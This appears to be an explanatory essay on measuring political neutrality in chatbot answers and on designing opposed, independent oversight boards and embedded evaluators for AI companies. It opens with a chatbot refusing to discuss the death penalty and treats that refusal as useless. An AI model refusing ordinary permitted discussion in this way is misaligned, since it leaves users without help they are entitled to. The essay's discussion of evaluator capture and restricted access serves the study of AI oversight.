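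An answer can be free of slant and still be useless, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss the death penalty. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, therefore proposed a more demanding target called maximum equal approval. The chatbot should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

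Suppose a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and a survey produces these imaginary results for four possible answers:

| Answer | Approval from supporters of the death penalty | Approval from opponents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Argues for abolition | 35% | 80% |
| Argues for keeping it | 78% | 38% |
| Declines to take part | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the case for each | 66% | 64% |

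The refusal has perfectly equal approval, but both sides prefer the last answer, so the rule discards it. Each of the other three is on what economists call the Pareto frontier, which means that no available answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From these, the rule picks the answer with the smallest gap:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval, and 𝒫 is the frontier. The gaps are 45, 40 and 2 points, so the last answer is selected.

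In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 20 disputed American issues. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and had five AI models answer them in their usual way. GPT also wrote answers arguing for each side and a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. Approval scores ranged from 0, for strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", to 1, for strong agreement.

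| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

(The usual answers from Gemini and Llama also scored higher with the liberal side.)

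People who disagreed about an issue could often accept the same answer. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and each side approved of it nearly as much as an answer that gave only its own case. Grok's usual answers were about equally popular with both sides, but not very popular, much like the refusal in the imaginary survey.

Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservative approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued the conservative case. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable.

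Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Opinions on the death penalty had very little connection with the usual divide between liberals and conservatives, so a panel of five Democrats and five Republicans could be badly lopsided on the question it had to judge. An organiser should ask candidates what they think about the issues as well as how they vote.

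### Whether approval shows accuracy

If an organiser counts a chatbot's answer as a failure when it treats one side unfairly, asking people from both sides is a direct way to find such failures. The panel can't miss a more authoritative answer, because none exists. For the death penalty question, whether both sides find the answer acceptable may be most of what the organiser wants to measure.

Approval is only a clue to whether a factual claim is true. Suppose the balanced answer leaves out a true and important finding about wrongful convictions. Including it might lower approval from 66% to 52% among supporters of the death penalty and raise it from 64% to 70% among opponents. Both versions are on the frontier, but including the finding widens the gap from 2 points to 18, so the rule selects the version that omits it. An invented statistic wouldn't change the answer's approval at all if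 neither side recognised it as invented.

Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't truth, but they expect their rule to encourage accuracy because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. In the example, opponents who knew about the finding might mark down an answer that left it out. The researchers leave to future work whether enough people would know. Their own data can't answer this because they chose issues that depend mainly on values. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness and bias also rose and fell together so closely that they seem to reflect one overall impression. Adding "Is this accurate?" to the questionnaire might just measure that impression again.

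Allen and colleagues provide better evidence that a mixed crowd can recognise facts, because they compared the crowd with fact-checkers. But their crowd did worst where the fact-checkers disagreed, and it judged news headlines, which are much simpler than many chatbot answers. Forum AI doubts, for example, that a typical rater could tell whether an answer about civilian casualties in a current war separates verified figures from provisional ones. If the answer fails to separate them, two people from opposite parties who have never read about the war will probably both miss the error.

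It also matters whether the two sides must agree to flag an answer or to pass it. Community Notes requires agreement before it publishes a correction, so a misleading post stays unmarked while the sides disagree. An AI panel could reverse that and pass an answer only if both sides approve. As in the earlier four-person example, acting on a flag from either side would catch many more failures but also raise more false alarms. A panel looking for failures should therefore let either side hold back an answer. It should then ask that side to explain its objection and send any factual part to someone who can check it.

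## Standing oversight bodies with opposed members

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. People immediately began arguing about whether the obvious candidates were independent enough. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the companies they would be checking.

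Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. They also pointed to links with AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

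METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and its spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading company are well suited to judging its models.

Beliefs about AI risk and personal ties to the company could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Someone who thinks AI may wipe out humanity might raise too many false alarms, while someone with friends or a spouse at the company might go easy on it. An organiser could reduce the false alarms by adding people who are less worried about AI, but those people might also have friends at the company.

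The most detailed attack, Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR is also small, with about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, shows that METR once denied being an auditor and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots.

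Money is harder to trace. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient Giving is a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded the 2023 project on AI risk. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR's reply about company funding doesn't address money that an investor gives through a charity.

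METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer the company fully controlled would probably not have written that, though a more hostile one might have gone further.

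Even evaluators with no friends at an AI company want it to invite them back. Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

### Trust, deadlock and capture

One response is to give a company's critics seats on a standing board. Supporters often care more about trust than about the share of problems the board catches. If a board that includes the company's fiercest critic says the company's chatbot is safe, more people will believe it, even if the critic found nothing the other members had missed.

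Opponents of these boards expect that the members may block each other until the board can't decide anything, or that the company may capture the board by choosing critics who give it little trouble. A captured board could be worse than none, because the public would trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

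Hiring several evaluators may not bring in much opposition. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to use several organisations and to incorporate "differing viewpoints". But in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring on the boards of the Forum's twelve member organisations and elsewhere. He also argues that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruists. If he is right, a company could hire several of them and still get reviewers who share the same blind spot.

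### Rival laboratories as reviewers

Elon Musk suggested a much stronger form of opposition, in which American and Chinese labs would review each other's models. Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete fiercely. But the US Treasury Secretary said there was an opening to discuss safety with Beijing.

A rival has a reason to look for faults, but it is also the reviewer a company most wants to hide its work from. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival lab is one of those developers, so it would probably never have seen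 the evidence.

Competitors may also want to damage each other whether or not they find a real fault. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's independence standard for not expressly barring an evaluator controlled by a competitor. Two labs that review each other every year might instead go easy on each other, each hoping for the same treatment. They might also miss the same faults if they train their models in similar ways.

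A safer version would let each lab write tests for the other's model and have a neutral organisation run them. The organisation could remove many false alarms by repeating any test that produced a failure, and each lab would see only the answers from the other's model. This would catch a chatbot that gives dangerous dieting advice, but not a failure that shows up only in the company's internal records.

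### Google's council

In March 2019, Google tried to build a board with varied views, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members included the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The council also included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

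More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some people had defended her appointment as adding diversity of thought, which the petitioners called a misuse of the language of diversity. Others objected to Gibbens because of her company's links to military technology. Acquisti resigned, and Google closed the council just over a week after announcing it.

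The council planned four meetings a year but never held one, so its failure doesn't show whether its members would have caught more problems than a like-minded group. The failure is some evidence that mixed membership doesn't automatically create trust. James might have reassured conservatives who distrusted Google, but her presence made many employees trust the council less.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, recommend that people with enough time and expertise, such as a special committee, choose the first members. They also warn that highly controversial members may put off other candidates. This advice is sensible, but a committee that avoids controversy may also exclude the people most likely to object. The committee could ask each side to nominate several people, then choose the nominees whom the other side finds easiest to work with.

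### Meta's Oversight Board

A formation committee chose the first members of Meta's Oversight Board, and a committee of board members selects later ones. Anyone can suggest a candidate. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The rules require them to come from different parts of the world.

Schuett and colleagues compare the board with Google's council and with one set up by Axon, the company that makes Tasers:

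| | Google's council | Axon's first board | Meta's board (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Who chose the first members | Google | Axon's directors | A formation committee |
| Power | Advice | Advice | Can overrule Meta on individual posts |
| Main setback | Closed after about a week | Nine members resigned in 2022 | None comparable |

Members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning in protest can attract attention, but it also removes the members most willing to object from the board.

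Meta's Oversight Board has more financial protection because Meta pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds the company that employs the members. Meta therefore can't cut the budget as soon as it dislikes a decision, although it appoints the trustees.

Meta's Oversight Board is diverse but not adversarial. Its members come from different countries and professions, but none of them represents Meta or the people whose posts Meta removed. They decide by majority vote, and a published decision can describe a minority view without naming who held it. Readers then learn what the objection was, but they can't tell whether the same member keeps raising objections that later prove right.

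An AI oversight board would need different powers from Meta's Oversight Board, which can order Meta to restore a post but can only recommend changes to its general policies. A chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks a question, so overturning one answer about the death penalty would do almost nothing. An AI board would need power over the rule that produced the answer, or over whether the company could release the model.

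### Commissions with seats for both parties

US law has long built opposition into many federal commissions by limiting how many members can come from one party. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party can hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation, so three commissioners from one party can block action against their own side.

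Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who resigned from the Federal Election Commission in 2017, reported that deadlocks rose from about 3% of its substantive enforcement votes in 2006 to about 30% in 2016. Her figures don't show how many of the blocked cases involved real violations. Defenders of the design say it stops whichever party is in power from using the commission to punish its opponents, which would be a serious kind of false alarm. The commission's four-vote rule resembles the bridging rule in Community Notes, because when the commission is evenly split, neither side can act without a vote from the other.

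A president could try to get around such a rule by appointing a member of the other party who secretly shares the president's views. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel checked for this in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using appointees' political donations to estimate their views. They found that the rules did bring in people with opposing views, especially in recent decades, as each party's members came to agree more with one another. The study is good evidence that reserved seats can produce real opposition, but it didn't test whether balanced commissions make better decisions.

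Reserving seats by party would work less well for AI if people in the same party disagreed about its dangers. A Republican and a Democrat could both think warnings about AI are exaggerated. The organiser would have to ask candidates what they think of the risks, as with the death penalty.

Party limits also don't guarantee that anyone fills the other party's seats. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, leaving only Republicans. The dismissals led to a Supreme Court case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, about whether Congress can protect such commissioners from removal. A few weeks after the dismissals, departures left the Federal Election Commission with three members, one fewer than it needs to act.

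A private AI board relies on its contract with the company for protection, so its founders can write stricter terms. Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and that a decision the company disliked should never count as a reason. The contract could also require the board to fill an empty opposition seat within a fixed time and let the departing member stay until then.

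### Why a fair procedure may not seem accurate

People can think a procedure is fair without thinking it finds the truth. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) tested Thibaut and Walker's 1978 theory, which linked adversarial procedure with justice and inquisitorial procedure with truth.

Sevier's first study found the same division in people's opinions. They thought adversarial procedure was better at producing justice than truth, and that inquisitorial procedure was better at producing truth than justice. They also thought adversarial procedure produced more justice than inquisitorial procedure did, but less truth. These are perceptions of courts, so they don't show which procedure is more accurate. But they are a good reason not to treat public trust in an opposed board as evidence that it catches more failures.

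In the second study, people's opinion of the adversarial system depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their opinion of the inquisitorial system did not. If the same is true of AI boards, the trust gained by having opposed members may be easily lost. A developer and its critics might both call the board fair when it opens, but whichever side loses the first big case might then stop believing in it.

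Perceived fairness matters most when an AI's failure involves values, such as a slanted answer on the death penalty. A board could therefore have neutral staff gather the facts and leave the contested judgements to its opposed members.

### Who appoints the members and who pays

If the company and its critics each appoint their own members, those members may act as advocates. The forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment gave different scores depending on which side they thought had hired them, after a short talk with that side. Commercial arbitration often deals with this problem by letting each party choose one arbitrator and having those two choose a third, who has the deciding vote. An AI board could do the same on a larger scale, with a neutral group casting the deciding votes when the company's appointees and the critics' appointees disagree.

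Who funds the evaluator matters too. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it from inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no settled system for funding this work exists yet. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the technology.

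Members may also care about their next job. Bak-Coleman says the Forum's standard overlooks recent employment at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. In his example, the company offers an evaluator a job at four times their current salary halfway through an evaluation. A board could require members to wait two years after leaving before they work for any company it judges, though some good candidates would then refuse to join.

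### Who can see the system

An opposed member who sees only what the company chooses to show is in much the same position as the challenger with a public chat window. Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off. A board inside the company gets information more easily, but its members find it harder to oppose managers who can disband it. An outside board is more independent but may have to rely on documents the company has selected, delayed or made hard to read.

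Placing independent evaluators inside an AI company is an attempt to combine independence with access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

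The timing of access can matter as much as the amount. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident happened during the developer's own testing. A board that meets four times a year and reads a summary before each release would have had little chance of noticing it.

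Critics don't all need the same access as the evaluators. Neutral staff could list the existing tests, and each member could then ask to see particular results under a duty of confidentiality. A member who worked for a competitor might see only a summary.

### What one dissenter can trigger

A board has to decide how many members must agree before it acts. As with the four-person panel, acting on a single objection would pause more safe releases, while requiring several would let through a fault that only one member recognised.

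The board could avoid this choice by requiring more members to agree on actions that would do more harm if mistaken. One member could demand a document or an extra test, since a mistaken demand would be only a small burden on the company. Two could pause a release for a fixed period while neutral staff investigated. Only a majority could rule that the system had failed. A lone member who spotted something unusual could then look for evidence to persuade a second person.

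The board also needs a rule for tied votes. If it tied on 30 out of 100 releases, requiring a majority to approve a release would block all 30, while requiring a majority to stop one would let all 30 go ahead. A company that wanted a weak board could therefore give sincere critics half the seats and require a majority to stop a release. For a model that might do serious harm, a tie should delay the release until somebody has investigated the disputed point. If the tie is over an answer that one side finds slightly slanted, the company could reasonably let the answer stand and publish the disagreement.

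### Whether to publish dissents

Published dissents let outsiders see objections that the majority rejected. This may give a lone member more influence, as the research on politically mixed panels of judges suggested. In its letter, the Forum similarly asks companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

Confidential evidence makes this harder. Under the terms proposed in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, companies could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, such as security and personal privacy. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could say whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A dissenting board member with the same right could at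 least tell the public that their objection rested on a test result the company had withheld.

A board that publishes dissents can choose whether to name the dissenters. Unsigned dissents, like those of Meta's board, protect members from pressure by the company or their own political allies. Anonymity may also help members listen to each other, since the politically mixed pairs who wrote notes together did better when they didn't know their partner's party. But if nobody learns who dissented, a member who was right about three dangerous releases gets no credit. The board could keep names private at first and publish them after a few years, when it is easier to judge who was right.
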